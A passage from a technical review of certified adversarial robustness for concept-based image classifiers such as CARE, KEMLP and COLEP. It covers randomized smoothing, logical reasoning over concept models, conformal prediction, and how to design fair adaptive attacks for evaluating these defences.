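AwA2 assigns attributes to species, not to individual pictures, so every fox picture has the label "has a tail", even if the tail is out of view. A concept model for "has a tail" therefore learns to sort 50 species into two groups, and it can do so by recognising species such as foxes without detecting a tail.

The 85 attributes work as a code that gives each species its own sequence of 85 yes-or-no answers. If noise causes a few wrong answers, the sequence is usually still closest to that of the right species. This technique, known as error-correcting output codes, can work even with arbitrary groupings of species. Attributes may still make a better code, because species that share an attribute often look alike, which makes the grouping easier to learn. Training the same pipeline with randomly chosen groupings could test this.

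This explanation fits the differences between the tasks. The code for the animals is long, averaging 31 attribute rules per species, while the road signs have fewer than four each. The road-sign classifier also already makes few mistakes, with 97.9% accuracy under light noise, so a code has little to correct.

The word test is a better example of real concepts, because the letters are visible in every picture. Its code is also unusually strong, because only 50 of the nearly 12 million possible five-letter sequences are valid answers. At σ = 0.25, a single noise-trained network reads a letter correctly 63.4% of the time and a whole word 42.0% of the time. If five letter readers each had 63.4% accuracy and made independent errors, at least three would be right 74% of the time, and three letters are enough to identify the word. CARE reaches 97.2% by also using the letter readers' confidence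 and the main model.

Independent errors are a more reasonable assumption here than under a direct attack, because the random noise on one letter has nothing to do with the noise on the next. Smoothing then turns good performance under random noise into a guarantee against every small attack. This is why redundancy among models can be so valuable for certification, even if those same models would be easy to fool together without smoothing. (Zhang and colleagues also ran actual attacks, but most of them targeted only the main model.)

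On the animal pictures, about four fifths of CARE's lead over the best baseline at a radius of 2.0 comes from recognising more noisy pictures, and the rest from recognising them more consistently. As the noise rises from σ = 0.25 to σ = 1.0, the single network's accuracy at a radius of 0 falls from 84.0% to 59.6%, while CARE's falls only from 96.6% to 87.0%. The best baseline at a radius of 2.0, which uses consistency training, recognises 54.0% of the pictures at a radius of 0 and still certifies two thirds of those at 2.0, giving 36.0%. With the same main model, CARE recognises 85.4% and certifies 72% of those, giving 61.8%. If it had certified only two thirds, it would still have reached about 57%.

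### Newer smoothing methods

If recognising noisy pictures matters most, there are other ways to do it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly because ordinary classifiers can't cope with Gaussian noise. Many recent methods first remove the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, but none of CARE's baselines does this.

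In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to give similar internal outputs for clean and noisy versions of a picture. They compared it with older methods on ImageNet, again certifying 500 pictures with 99.9% confidence.

| Method on ImageNet | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
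| Single noise-trained network | 67.0% | 37.0% | 19.0% | 1 min 20 s |
| Ensemble, using the method of Horváth and colleagues | 65.6% | 44.6% | 28.6% | 4 min |
| Diffusion denoiser, then a classifier | 76.2% | 41.4% | 21.2% | 3 min 52 s |
| Lei and colleagues' largest network | 77.4% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 1 min 41 s |

Voting can also help with smoothing. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports higher certified accuracy when each noisy picture goes through the denoiser five times and the classifier takes a majority vote.

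These scores aren't directly comparable with CARE's 61.8%, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and AwA2 has 50. But the AwA2 baselines may be weak. A single noise-trained network certifies 22.8% of AwA2 images at a radius of 2.0, hardly more than the 19.0% on ImageNet, although 50 species should be much easier to tell apart than 1,000 classes. Stronger baselines might therefore reduce CARE's lead. Testing CARE's rules on top of a 2025 denoiser would show whether concept models add less to a main model that already handles noise well, or benefit from the same denoising and keep their advantage.

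CARE's evaluation procedure, at least, is still current. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also certifies 500 ImageNet images with 10,000 noisy copies at 99.9% confidence. It introduces a tighter confidence interval, which could increase CARE's radii without changing the pipeline.

Computing time is a more serious obstacle for a pipeline with many models. CARE's main model and 85 attribute models are all ResNet-50 networks, a standard medium-sized design, so certifying one animal picture with 10,000 noisy copies takes 860,000 network runs, not counting the models for broader groups. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to run one ResNet-50 on 100,000 copies. At that speed, CARE would need about 16 minutes per picture. A prediction without a certificate may need only 100 copies, but that still means 8,600 network runs.

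*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these runs. The method puts the picture through the network once, estimates mathematically how noise would spread through it, and then samples from a simple distribution over the labels. This reduces the computation needed for certification by nearly a factor of ten on standard hardware and makes certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. It also removes the need to train the networks on noisy pictures. But the calculation treats the network as approximately linear near the picture, so the sampled labels come from an approximation of the classifier, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is. A pipeline with a graph network on top of 86 other networks would be harder to approximate than a single classifier.

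Another option is to avoid random noise. *LipNeXt* extends a method with deterministic guarantees to networks with a billion parameters. The method limits how quickly a network's outputs can change as the input changes, so it needs no sampling and avoids the one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong certificate. Certifying CARE this way would require building every concept model and the graph network under such limits, whereas smoothing works with any models.

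## Can guarantees be passed from the separate models to the final answer?

CARE's certificates treat the models and rules as a single black box, but another kind of certificate uses the rules directly. It bounds how far an attack of a given size can move each model's output, then uses those bounds to calculate how far the final answer can move. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the final version of a 2020 paper on sensing-reasoning pipelines, develops this method for Markov logic networks. *COLEP* extends it to predictions that can contain several labels.

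### Two limits joined together

Yang and colleagues call the main model and the concept models "sensors". Each sensor gives the probability that a statement such as "this is a cat" is true, and a classifier with many classes counts as a group of sensors. The reasoning step takes all these probabilities and returns a new one, R(X), for the final answer on input X. The pipeline is robust on that input, with limits C_I and C_E, if

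|R(X + η) − R(X)| ≤ C_E for every perturbation η with ‖η‖ₚ ≤ C_I

For example, if no perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 or less can change the final probability by more than 0.1, a stop sign that starts with a probability of 0.65 stays at or above 0.55 and keeps its label.

The definition has two parts. Sensing robustness means that a perturbation within C_I changes the probability from sensor i by at most C_i. Reasoning robustness means that if every sensor's probability changes by up to its C_i, in any combination, the final probability changes by at most C_E. Together these imply that the whole pipeline is robust, because any perturbation within C_I produces a combination of changes that the second part covers. Like CARE's certificates, this argument doesn't require errors to be independent.

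Randomized smoothing can provide the first part. If a sensor's average probability over many noisy copies of a picture is g, a perturbation of length C_I keeps that average between Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − C_I/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + C_I/σ), where σ is the noise level. For example, if C_I is half of σ, an average of 0.90 stays between 0.78 and 0.96.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the second part with a stop sign. An attack can push the stop-sign sensor's output as low as 0.3, so that sensor has no certificate. The outputs of the sensors for an octagon and for the word STOP both stay at 0.9 or above. After the pipeline applies the rules "stop signs are octagonal" and "a sign with the word STOP is a stop sign", its output for "stop sign" cannot fall below 0.7, which is enough for a certificate.

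Two equal rule weights of about 2.6 would produce that result. The increase would come entirely from the permissive rule about the word STOP, which on its own would raise the lower limit from 0.30 to 0.72. The octagon rule on its own would reduce it to 0.28.

### A cat, an animal and one rule

Yang and colleagues also use the rule "if it is a cat, it is an animal", with a weight of 5.3. Breaking the rule divides a world's score by e^5.3, or about 200. Suppose that on a picture of a cat, the cat sensor gives 0.90 and the animal sensor gives 0.60. The four possible worlds then have these scores:

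- cat and animal: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54
- cat but not animal: 0.9 × 0.4 / 200 = 0.0018
- animal but not cat: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
- neither: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

The worlds with an animal contribute 0.60 to the total of 0.642, so the probability of "animal" rises from 0.60 to 0.93. The probability of "cat" falls from 0.90 to 0.84.

Both final probabilities increase when either sensor's probability increases, so the worst case occurs when both sensors' probabilities are at their lower limits. The table shows these limits for perturbations of different lengths, in multiples of the noise level σ.

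| Length of perturbation | Cat sensor alone | Animal sensor alone | "Cat" after the rule | "Animal" after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 0.5σ | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 0.75σ | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The rule strengthens the guarantee for "animal" but weakens the one for "cat". The animal sensor alone has no certificate at 0.5σ, but with the rule, "animal" has one even at 0.75σ. The cat sensor alone has a certificate at 0.75σ, but the rule removes it because a low probability of "animal" counts as evidence against "cat". A rule can therefore weaken the guarantee for a reliable sensor by connecting it to an unreliable one.

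### Why checking the rules is as hard as counting

The calculation was easy because two statements have only four worlds. In general, the final probability is Z₁/Z₂, where Z₁ is the total score of the worlds in which the answer is "yes" and Z₂ is the total score of all worlds. Computing these totals can be #P-complete. Yang and colleagues prove that checking robustness is no easier, because an efficient program for checking it could also be used to estimate the probability.

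Their proof adds an adjustable bonus, β, to the log-score of every "yes" world. If Z₀ is the total for the "no" worlds, the probability of "yes" becomes

e^β Z₁ / (Z₀ + e^β Z₁)

A small change in β has the largest effect when this probability is one half. If the original probability is 0.1, the odds are 1 to 9, and changing β by 0.1 near zero moves the probability by about 0.009. Near β = 2.2, the same change moves it by about 0.025, because a bonus of 2.2 multiplies the "yes" score by 9 and makes the odds even. A robustness checker only reports whether a change can exceed a chosen limit, but we can find the most sensitive point by asking repeatedly with different limits and values of β. That point gives the original odds. The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

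This result concerns the worst case. Exact inference is still fast when the rules form a tree, such as "cats are animals" and "dogs are animals". But fast inference isn't enough, because each run gives the final probability for only one set of sensor outputs, and an attack can produce any outputs within the limits.

If all the other sensors stay fixed, the final probability in the formula can only move in one direction as one sensor's probability rises. The search for its highest and lowest values can therefore be limited to combinations where every sensor's probability is at one end of its range. There are four such combinations with two sensors and about 10¹⁵ with 50.

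*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) studies the same problem for a broader group of systems, in which a neural network extracts symbols from an input and a second component reasons about them with probabilities. It proves that passing exact limits through the reasoning component is NP^#P-hard. Roughly, this means the problem would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve counting problems instantly, because it would still have to search the combinations. Any method that is efficient for all such systems therefore has to accept approximate limits.

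### A bound that works with any inference method

Yang and colleagues avoid the search by bounding Z₁ and Z₂ separately. Their algorithm needs an inference oracle, meaning any program that can compute the two totals for given sensor outputs. The upper bound on the final probability is

log R ≤ max over ε of [ log Z₁(ε) + Σ λ_i s_i(ε_i) ] − min over ε′ of [ log Z₂(ε′) + Σ λ_i s_i(ε′_i) ]

Here ε and ε′ are two sets of allowed changes to the sensors' probabilities, and s_i is the resulting shift in the log-odds of sensor i. The λ values are adjustable numbers. The same λ terms appear in both brackets and would cancel if ε and ε′ were equal, so the bound holds for any λ.

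The extra terms make each bracket easy to optimise. When a sensor's log-odds rise by one unit, log Z₁ and log Z₂ each rise by between 0 and 1, so both brackets rise with that sensor's probability if λ_i is 0 or more, and fall if λ_i is −1 or less. The algorithm only uses λ values in these two ranges, so the sign of λ_i determines which end of each sensor's range to use, and the algorithm doesn't need to search the combinations. It tries many sets of λ values and keeps the lowest upper bound. A similar procedure gives the lower bound. Stopping early makes the bounds looser, but they are still valid.

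The choice of λ matters even with one sensor and no rules. Suppose an attack can move the sensor's probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, so the correct upper limit is 0.6. With λ = 0, the formula uses a probability of 0.6 in Z₁ and 0.4 in Z₂, which gives a bound of 0.9. With λ = −1, it gives exactly 0.6.

### Primates, share prices and half the sensors

The 2020 version had two experiments. One used PrimateNet, a set of primate pictures from ImageNet with rules that connect species to broader groups. More than 50% of the pictures kept their certificates when an attacker could target half the sensors with perturbations of L2 norm 0.5. The other experiment extracted facts about share prices from financial news.

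An attacker who can target only half the sensors is weaker than the one CARE's certificate covers. When all the sensors receive the same picture, they also receive the same perturbation, which may affect more than half of them. Assuming that an attacker can target only half the sensors would be more reasonable if they had separate inputs, such as different cameras or articles from different publishers.

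The final version tests five image and text datasets. Yang and colleagues report significantly higher certified robustness than the leading methods for neural networks without rules. They also give more attention to road signs, and credit KEMLP with showing that rules help against actual attacks.

### Sets of labels instead of one answer

In *COLEP*, Kang and colleagues apply the same two-part approach to conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels. The user chooses the coverage, which is the share of cases in which the set should contain the right label, such as 90%.

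Suppose a road-sign classifier has 99 calibration pictures, which have known labels and weren't part of its training data. Each picture's score is one minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, so a higher score means a worse prediction. For 90% coverage, the method takes the 90th smallest score as its threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the prediction set for a new picture contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the classifier gives "Speed Limit 50" a probability of 0.60, "Speed Limit 20" 0.25, "Speed Limit 120" 0.10 and "stop sign" 0.05, the set contains only the first two.

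The guarantee comes from ranking. If the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the scores, so it has a 90% chance of being in the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, although a poor classifier needs larger sets. Coverage is only useful alongside set size, since a set of all 12 signs would always contain the correct one.

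An attack breaks the ranking argument because the new picture no longer comes from the same source. The attacker can lower the right label's probability enough to remove that label from the set, so coverage can fall well below 90%.

### A circuit for each kind of knowledge

COLEP first uses its concept models to correct the main model's probabilities. For each sign, it divides the total score of the worlds that contain the sign by the total for all worlds. The scores follow the same formula as in a Markov logic network, but COLEP computes them with probabilistic circuits.

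A probabilistic circuit is a network of additions and multiplications that computes probabilities. The bottom nodes are simple distributions, such as a 90% chance that "stop sign" is true. Product nodes multiply the values below them, and sum nodes take weighted averages. The inputs to a product node must involve different statements, and the inputs to a sum node must all involve the same ones. Under these two conditions, a single pass from bottom to top can add up the probabilities of a whole set of worlds. Two passes give the probability of any one statement, in time proportional to the number of nodes.

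The method is therefore fast only if the circuit is small. COLEP's circuit, as Kang and colleagues describe it, has one product node for every combination of true and false statements. Twelve signs and four shapes would need 65,536 product nodes, and 50 animals would need more than 10¹⁵ before adding any concepts. A practical version for animals has to leave out most combinations, such as those where one animal is both a fox and a dolphin.

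COLEP also limits circuit size by using a separate circuit for each group of rules. For road signs, these groups cover shape, border colour and content. Each circuit corrects the main model's probability, and COLEP averages the results, giving more weight to the circuits that are most often right.

This averaging makes the corrections weaker. Kang and colleagues give the example of an attacked speed limit sign that the main model calls a stop sign with a probability of 0.9. The octagon detector gives a probability of 0. With a rule weight of w, the corrected probability is

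0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^w)

In the experiments, w is 1.5, which gives 0.67. This correction lowers the probability of "stop sign", but it is still the more likely answer. If the colour and content circuits contradict "stop sign" just as strongly, each also gives 0.67, and so does the average. A single network with all three rules would give 0.09, because evidence from different rules would add up. Even a partial correction can still remove a wrong label from a conformal set, though, because the label's probability doesn't have to fall below one half.

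### From intervals to certified coverage

Kang and colleagues certify COLEP by first using smoothing to find the range of probabilities each model can output under attack. They then pass these ranges through the circuits with a formula that needs no search.

The formula requires each statement in a circuit to appear only in the "if" part of the rules or only in the "then" part. In the shape circuit, for example, signs are always in the "if" part and shapes in the "then" part. Under this restriction, raising the probability of an "if" statement makes broken rules more likely, while raising that of a "then" statement makes them less likely. The direction of each statement's effect is therefore known in both parts of the calculation, the worlds with the target sign and those without it.

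The two parts of the formula sometimes require the same detector to be at opposite ends of its range at once, which no real attack could achieve. This may make the limit only slightly looser. Suppose "Speed Limit 50" has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, "Speed Limit 20" between 0.1 and 0.3, and their shared round border between 0.6 and 0.9. With rule weights of 1.5, the exact lower limit for "Speed Limit 50" is 0.62, and the formula gives 0.61.

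COLEP can use the resulting ranges in two ways. The first keeps the coverage at 90% by making the sets larger. COLEP calculates the worst score each calibration picture could have under attack, then takes the threshold from those scores. In the road-sign example, this might raise the threshold from 0.85 to 0.92, so any label with a probability of at least 0.08 enters the set. "Speed Limit 120" would then join the other two speed limits. Most of the extra calculation happens once, during calibration.

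The second way keeps the ordinary sets and calculates how far an attack could reduce their coverage. If 78% of the calibration pictures still score 0.85 or less in the worst case, the certified coverage is about 78%. It can't go above 90%, the coverage without an attack.

The argument for both guarantees has a gap when there are many classes. COLEP turns the task into one yes-or-no question per class, calibrates each question on all the pictures, and puts a class in the final set if "yes" is plausible. Kang and colleagues argue that 90% coverage on every question gives the final set at least 90% coverage. But with 12 equally common signs, always answering "no" is right 91.7% of the time on each question and produces an empty final set. A main model that gives every sign a probability of 1/12 would cause this problem with the ordinary sets.

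Calibrating each question only on pictures of the relevant sign would fix the argument, because the guarantee would then hold for each sign separately. COLEP's measured coverage under attack is above 90%, so the gap affects the proof more than the reported results. A smaller issue is that COLEP also uses the calibration pictures to choose each circuit's weight, but the ranking argument requires everything except the threshold to be fixed already.

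### Smaller sets on three datasets

Kang and colleagues tested COLEP on the 12 road signs from GTSRB, on CIFAR-10 and on the animals in AwA2. COLEP used three circuits and 28 rules for the road signs. For CIFAR-10, it used three circuits and 30 rules about whether something is an animal or a vehicle, where it is found, and features such as legs or wheels. For the animals, it used four circuits and 187 rules about broader groups, diet, appearance and fur colour. They set the target coverage at 90% and used about 1,000 calibration pictures for each dataset.

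The comparison method, RSCP (Gendler et al., 2022), is an earlier form of conformal prediction that applies smoothing to a single model. COLEP has higher certified coverage than RSCP on all three datasets at L2 radii of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and the advantage is largest at 0.5.

The table shows coverage and average set size under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.25, using the larger sets that allow for attacks.

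| Dataset | Classes | RSCP coverage | COLEP coverage | RSCP set size | COLEP set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 12 | 96.8% | 97.0% | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.0% | 92.3% | 3.56 | 2.55 |
| Animals | 50 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 5.98 | 4.57 |

COLEP's sets are 10% smaller for road signs, 28% smaller for CIFAR-10 and 24% smaller for animals, with slightly higher coverage in each case. As with CARE, the gain is smallest for road signs. The CIFAR-10 sets still contain a quarter of all the labels on average, even with half the usual L2 budget.

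For road signs, Kang and colleagues also report a test with projected gradient descent, and its coverage and set sizes at the 90% target match the AutoAttack results to every printed digit. Two different attacks are unlikely to give identical figures for both methods, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other. In the projected gradient descent test, COLEP's sets are also smaller at the other two targets, with 1.34 labels instead of 1.63 at 85% and 2.53 instead of 2.96 at 95%.

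The comparison between COLEP and RSCP doesn't separate the value of the rules from that of the extra models and labels, because RSCP uses only one model and the results don't include an ordinary ensemble. Tests with one group of rules at a time show that the type of concept matters. Border colour helps most on the road signs, and location helps most on CIFAR-10. Kang and colleagues suggest this is because some concepts are easier for a network to learn, as colours are easier to detect than shapes. Using all the groups together gives the highest certified coverage.

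### When COLEP provably beats a single model

Kang and colleagues prove that COLEP probably has higher coverage than its main model when the calibration pictures are clean and the test pictures are attacked. The proof assumes that the main model is right more than half the time on clean pictures and less than half the time on attacked ones. It also assumes, as COLEP's accuracy theorem does, that the reasoning step moves probabilities in the right direction on average.

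The last condition is hard to meet with preventative rules alone. A rule such as "stop signs are octagonal" can lower the probability of "stop sign" but can never raise it. The theorem requires the probability of the right class to rise, so some rules have to be permissive. Kang and colleagues give the example that the word STOP identifies a stop sign. However, their examples for the shape circuit are all preventative: stop signs are octagonal, speed limit signs are square, and "turn left" signs are round. The theorem doesn't cover a pipeline with only preventative rules, but such a pipeline can still produce smaller sets, because it can lower the probabilities of wrong labels much more than that of the right one.

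Permissive rules are guaranteed to help only if the product of the linked models' confidence levels exceeds 1/(2 − e^−w), which is 0.56 for a rule weight of 1.5. If each model has a confidence of 0.9, the product stays above 0.56 for at most five linked models.

The guarantee also requires many calibration pictures. Suppose the main model is right on 98% of clean pictures and the reasoning step raises the average probability of correct answers on them by 0.1. With the 973 calibration pictures in the road-sign experiment, the theorem's limit on the chance of failure is above 1, so it provides no information. Bringing the calibration part of that limit below 5% would take about 2,350 pictures. An improvement of 0.01 is more realistic for a classifier that is already 98% accurate, but it would require about 340,000 pictures.

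### Compared with smoothing the whole pipeline

The three certificates make different promises, even when they use the same noise.

| Method | What the certificate limits | What it applies to | What smoothing averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | changes to the final label | one picture | the final labels |
| Sensing-reasoning pipeline | movement of the final probability | one picture | each sensor's probability |
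| COLEP | how often the set misses the right label | an average over pictures | each model's probability |

CARE or the sensing-reasoning pipeline can guarantee the answer for a single stop sign. COLEP can't, because 90% coverage allows its sets to miss the right label on one picture in ten, and an attacker could look for those pictures.

Smoothing still takes a lot of computation when the models are certified separately, because every model has to process thousands of noisy copies of the input. Kang and colleagues use 100,000. They report that one forward pass takes 13.5 milliseconds with COLEP and 13.2 with a single model on road signs, and 35.6 and 35.2 on animals. These times are for a single copy, assuming the concept models run in parallel, so they show that the circuits are fast but not that the total computation is small.

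Certifying each model separately reduces the computation needed for the reasoning step. CARE runs its graph network on every noisy copy, while the other two methods first average each model's outputs and then reason about the resulting ranges. Separate certificates therefore make slow but exact inference more practical. They also let engineers change a rule without running the neural networks again, or use a different certification method for each model.

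But each range has its own chance of being wrong. With 100 models and 99.9% confidence in each range, the confidence that all of them are right could be as low as 90%. Raising the overall confidence to 99.9% requires 99.999% confidence in each range, which makes the ranges wider unless there are more noisy copies.

The larger loss comes from assuming that one perturbation can do the maximum damage to every model at once. In the cat example, a perturbation of length 0.75σ reduced the lower limit for "cat" to 0.43. That calculation used the full length against both the cat sensor and the animal sensor. If the sensors have flat decision boundaries and are weakest in perpendicular directions, the attacker has to divide the perturbation between them. The true lower limit is then about 0.56, so the label is safe even though the method can't certify it.

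The problem grows with the number of models. If the weakest directions of 100 models are all at right angles to each other, a perturbation that affects the models equally can move each only a tenth as far as the method assumes. If the models share a weakest direction, the assumption is accurate, because one perturbation can move them all the full distance. The method therefore most underestimates the robustness of concept models that fail in different ways, which are the most useful for defence. Smoothing the whole pipeline avoids this problem because it accounts for the effect of a single perturbation on all the models together.

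## What happens when the attacker targets every model at once?

*CARE* argues for concept pipelines on the grounds that an attacker would struggle to fool several models at once while keeping their outputs consistent with the rules. To pass off a dolphin as a panda, a single perturbation within the allowed budget would have to make the main model output "panda", make the "furry" detector fire and stop the "flippers" detector from firing.

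An end-to-end attack, in which the attacker optimises the perturbation against every model and the final vote together, would test this argument directly. A limited literature search found no independent attack of this kind on KEMLP, CARE or COLEP (the pipeline by Kang and colleagues). The evidence comes from CARE's own experiments and from attacks on other defences that combine several models.

### CARE's own attacks

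In CARE's main attack experiment, the attacker targets only the main model, and the researchers then run the resulting picture through the whole pipeline. Because the main model is smoothed, each of the attack's 100 steps averages the model's confidence over 100 noisy copies of the picture and moves the picture in the direction that lowers confidence in the correct label. The table shows accuracy at the largest L2 budget for each task.

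| Task | Noise level σ | L2 budget | Single network | Best baseline | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1.0 | 3.0 | 25.8% | 31.6% | 68.6% |
| Words | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 80.2% |
| Road signs | 0.12 | 1.8 | 31.3% | 52.3% | 52.5% |

The comparison favours CARE, because the attack targets the whole defence when it is a single network, but only one of the many models in CARE. Even with this advantage, CARE beats the best baseline on road signs by only one picture.

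Larger perturbations defeat the animal pipeline even when the attacker ignores the concept models. With light noise (σ = 0.25) and an L-infinity budget of eight levels, CARE's accuracy is 3.4%. A perturbation that uses this whole budget has an L2 length of about 12, four times the largest L2 budget in the table. Either the perturbation also fooled many concept models, or the graph network gave the main model too much influence. With heavy noise (σ = 1.0), accuracy under the same attack is 37.2%.

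*CARE* attributes its robustness partly to attacks transferring poorly between models. The researchers tested this by attacking each of 12 animal models (the main model and 11 attribute models) with an L2 budget of 3.0 and running the resulting pictures through the others. They report that each attack affected only a few other models. In a separate example with a budget of 6.0, an attack that changed the main model's answer from "dolphin" to "panda" also changed the outputs for "paws" and "spots". "Flippers", "swims" and most other attributes stayed correct, and CARE recovered the right answer.

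Low transfer is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because it only measures whether a perturbation made to fool one model also happens to fool the others. Suppose four models are equally easy to fool, have flat decision boundaries, and are weakest in directions perpendicular to each other. A perturbation that fools one model by moving the input in its weakest direction has no effect on the other three, so transfer is zero. But adding the four perturbations together fools all four models, and by Pythagoras' theorem the sum is only twice as long as each part. Fooling 25 such models would take a perturbation five times as long as fooling one.

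The closest thing to a joint attack is in CARE's appendix, and it covers only the word task. The attacker raises the average loss of the word classifier and the letter readers. The next table compares this attack with the one on the word classifier alone, at σ = 0.25, and includes CARE's certified accuracy on the same 500 words as a lower limit.

| L2 budget | Attack on the word classifier | Attack on words and letters | Certified accuracy |
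|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 90.0% | 88.6% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 84.2% | 74.2% | 43.6% |
| 1.2 | 80.2% | 58.6% | 0% |

Including the letter readers in the attack makes little difference at the smallest budget but lowers accuracy by more than 21 points at the largest. The best possible attack could lower accuracy further. At a budget of 0.8, CARE's true robust accuracy could be from about 44% to 74%, and at 1.2 nothing can be certified with this amount of noise.

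This attack is probably far from the best possible. Its objective leaves out the graph network that produces the final answer. It also rewards the attacker for making an already fooled letter reader even more wrong, which wastes part of the budget. The word classifier with consistency training keeps 19.8% accuracy under the joint attack at a budget of 1.2, compared with 0.4% when the attacker targets it alone. A stronger attack would choose another word from the list, push every model towards it, and include the graph network in the calculation.

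Still, the word task favors the defenders' argument. Any three letters identify a word, so an attacker has to change at least three to spell another word on the list. The attacker also has to spread the budget across separate parts of the picture, whereas CARE's animal detectors are all applied to the same animal. CARE does not include a joint attack on either the animals or the road signs.

For the animals, the certificates partly make up for this. At σ = 1.0 and a radius of 2.4, CARE has a certified accuracy of 56.0%, while no baseline at any noise level exceeds 38.6% under an actual attack of that size. A joint attack therefore can't remove CARE's lead within that small radius. KEMLP has no certificates, so there is no proven limit on how far a better attack could lower its accuracy.

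### How many models does the attacker need?

The attacker only has to fool enough models to change the result of the vote. For example, an attacker might try to make KEMLP's twelve-sign pipeline classify a stop sign as "Speed Limit 50". As in the earlier worked example, the main model has a weight of 2, each detector has a weight of 3, and there is no bias. The table shows how many points each model adds to the lead of "stop sign" over "Speed Limit 50".

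| Model | Points when correct | Points when fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | +2 | −2 |
| Permissive octagon detector | +3 | 0 |
| Preventative octagon detector | 0 | −3 |
| Preventative round-border detector | +3 | 0 |
| Digit reader | 0 | −3 |
| Total | +8 | −8 |

"Stop sign" loses 4 points if the attacker fools the main model and 3 for each detector fooled. Fooling two models isn't enough to overcome a lead of 8, but fooling any three is.

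Some sets of three networks are much easier to fool than others. If a perturbation makes the octagonal border look round, both octagon detectors miss the octagon and the round-border detector fires. The lead of 8 becomes a deficit of 1, and the pipeline gets the sign wrong even though the main model and the digit reader are both correct. All three fooled detectors use the same border pixels, and the same visual change fools each of them.

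The false outputs don't have to fit the rules, either, because breaking a rule lowers an answer's score but doesn't exclude it. Suppose the attacker fools the main model, the permissive octagon detector and the digit reader. "Speed Limit 50" then wins by 2 points, even though the rules require a round border and the round-border detector hasn't fired. The rules in CARE's Markov logic network work the same way, so the claim that the attacker must produce logically consistent outputs is too strong.

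KEMLP's shared preprocessing may make this attack easier, because all 18 concept models depend on GrabCut to cut out the sign. If a perturbation spoils the cut enough that no detector fires, every candidate sign loses the weight of its preventative rule. If those weights are equal, the losses cancel and the main model alone determines the answer. The attacker would then have to defeat only GrabCut and the main model. GrabCut still cut out the sign in the attacked pictures that Gürel and colleagues show, but they designed none of their attacks to mislead it.

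### How to build a fair test

According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attack has to come after the defence is completely specified. If the defenders then change the defence, they need a new attack.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, recommend keeping the attack as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent on the whole defence, and adding complexity only when that fails. For a concept pipeline, this means writing the final vote as one number that the attacker can lower. KEMLP's log-odds for a yes-or-no question almost provide this number already. The obstacle is that each model's output is 0 or 1, so a small change to the picture usually changes nothing. The attacker can use the networks' probabilities instead:

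score = b + w\*(2p\* − 1) + Σ w_i p_i − Σ w_j (1 − p_j)

Here p\* is the main model's probability for "stop sign", and p_i and p_j are the probabilities that the permissive and preventative detectors fire. On a real stop sign, the attacker looks for a perturbation that minimizes the score, then tests it on the real pipeline, which uses 0-or-1 votes.

Tramèr and colleagues say that a loss function should be consistent, meaning that a better score should always correspond to a stronger attack. This score isn't fully consistent, because lowering a detector's probability from 0.4 to 0.1 improves the score even though the detector had already stopped firing at 0.4. A more careful score would stop rewarding the attacker once a detector has changed its vote.

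Attacking parts such as GrabCut requires another technique, backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the real component when computing the pipeline's answer, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For a step that cleans up the picture, the attacker can often assume that the step leaves the picture unchanged. With GrabCut, the attacker could treat the current cut-out as fixed, work out how to change the pixels inside it, and run GrabCut again after each change. For the edge operator, the approximation could be a smooth filter. If no approximation works, the attacker can use a query attack instead.

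If a defence adds random noise, the gradient from one run may point in a useless direction, so the attacker averages the gradients from many runs, a method called expectation over transformation. CARE's attack on the main model already does this with 100 noisy copies. Extending the attack to all of CARE would be easier in one respect than attacking KEMLP, because CARE's graph network is differentiable.

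A failed attack doesn't show that a defence is robust unless there is evidence that the attack is sound. One check is to raise the budget until the attack should be certain to succeed. With an L-infinity budget of half the brightness scale, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If accuracy stays well above that level, the attack is faulty. Another check compares the adaptive attack with one that ignores the defence. Tramèr and colleagues treat similar results as a warning sign, because knowledge of the defence should help. KEMLP's attack on a copy of the whole pipeline fails this check, because it does less damage than the attack on the main model alone.

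Evaluators should score each picture by the attack that works best on it. Suppose one attack fools the pipeline on half the pictures and another fools it on the other half. Either attack alone gives 50% robust accuracy, but an attacker who can try both succeeds every time. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends this per-picture scoring.

### Earlier defences that combined several models

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether several weak defences could combine to form a strong one. They attacked three combinations, each with a single objective that covered all its components.

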